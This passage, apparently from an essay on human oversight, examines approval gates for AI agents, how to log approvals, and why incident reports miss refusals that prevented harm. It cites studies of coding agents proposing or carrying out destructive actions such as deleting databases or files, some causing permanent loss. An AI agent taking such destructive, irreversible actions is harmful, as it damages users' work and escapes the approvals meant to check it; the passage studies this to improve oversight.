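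Ben Green made a similar argument about policy in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require, so the policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable and let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly meets this standard by requiring that overseers be able to understand and override a high-risk system.

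The main reply is that a named approver still has a duty to object and leaves a record. Without one, a company can blame the software, its supplier or nobody in particular. The Cigna case supports this. The doctors' signatures on the denial letters may have protected Cigna at first, but the company's spreadsheets also counted each doctor's denials, and reporters later used these records as evidence of how fast the doctors worked. California's requirement that a doctor or other qualified professional make such decisions also gave patients a legal argument.

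There is a stronger case for keeping approval records than for blaming the people named in them. A log that contains only a name, a time and the word "approved" makes it easy to blame the user. A better log would also record what the request displayed, how long it was on the screen and how many others the user had answered that day. Investigators could then tell whether a careful person would have had the time and information to refuse. If not, whoever designed the request or set the workload should be held mainly responsible.

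### What never becomes an incident

Incident reports can't show how often approval gates prevented harm. When a user refuses to let an agent delete a database, there is usually nothing to report. Suppose two products each produce 50 incidents in a year. In the first, agents proposed 58 harmful actions and users stopped eight. In the second, agents proposed 500 and users stopped 450. The approval gate caught 14% of harmful actions in the first product and 90% in the second, but the incident reports would look the same.

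The reports also can't establish how much automatic approval adds to the risk, because that depends on how much people use it. Let *a* be the share of reports that involve automatic approval and *s* its share of all use. Then:

relative rate of reports = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)].

In the 290 reports, *a* is 28%. The result depends heavily on *s*, which nobody has measured across all the products.

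| Share of use with automatic approval | Rate of reports compared with other use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as high |
| 25% | 1.1 times as high |
| 40% | 0.6 times as high |

A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks off, which would make the rate of reported incidents about the same with and without checks. But that figure covers one product, and people may choose automatic approval for safer work or forget to mention it in a report.

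People are also more likely to report disasters than minor problems. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their files, 40% involved some permanent loss. Tang, Chen and colleagues searched ordinary coding sessions for breakdowns, and only 0.07% of the breakdowns they found caused damage that was hard to reverse. The two studies defined their cases differently, but much of the gap probably exists because few people complain publicly about a file they quickly restored.

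With users' permission, companies could save refused commands and run a sample of them in disposable copies of the users' projects. This would reveal some of the successes missing from incident reports by showing which refusals had prevented damage and which had only stopped useful work.
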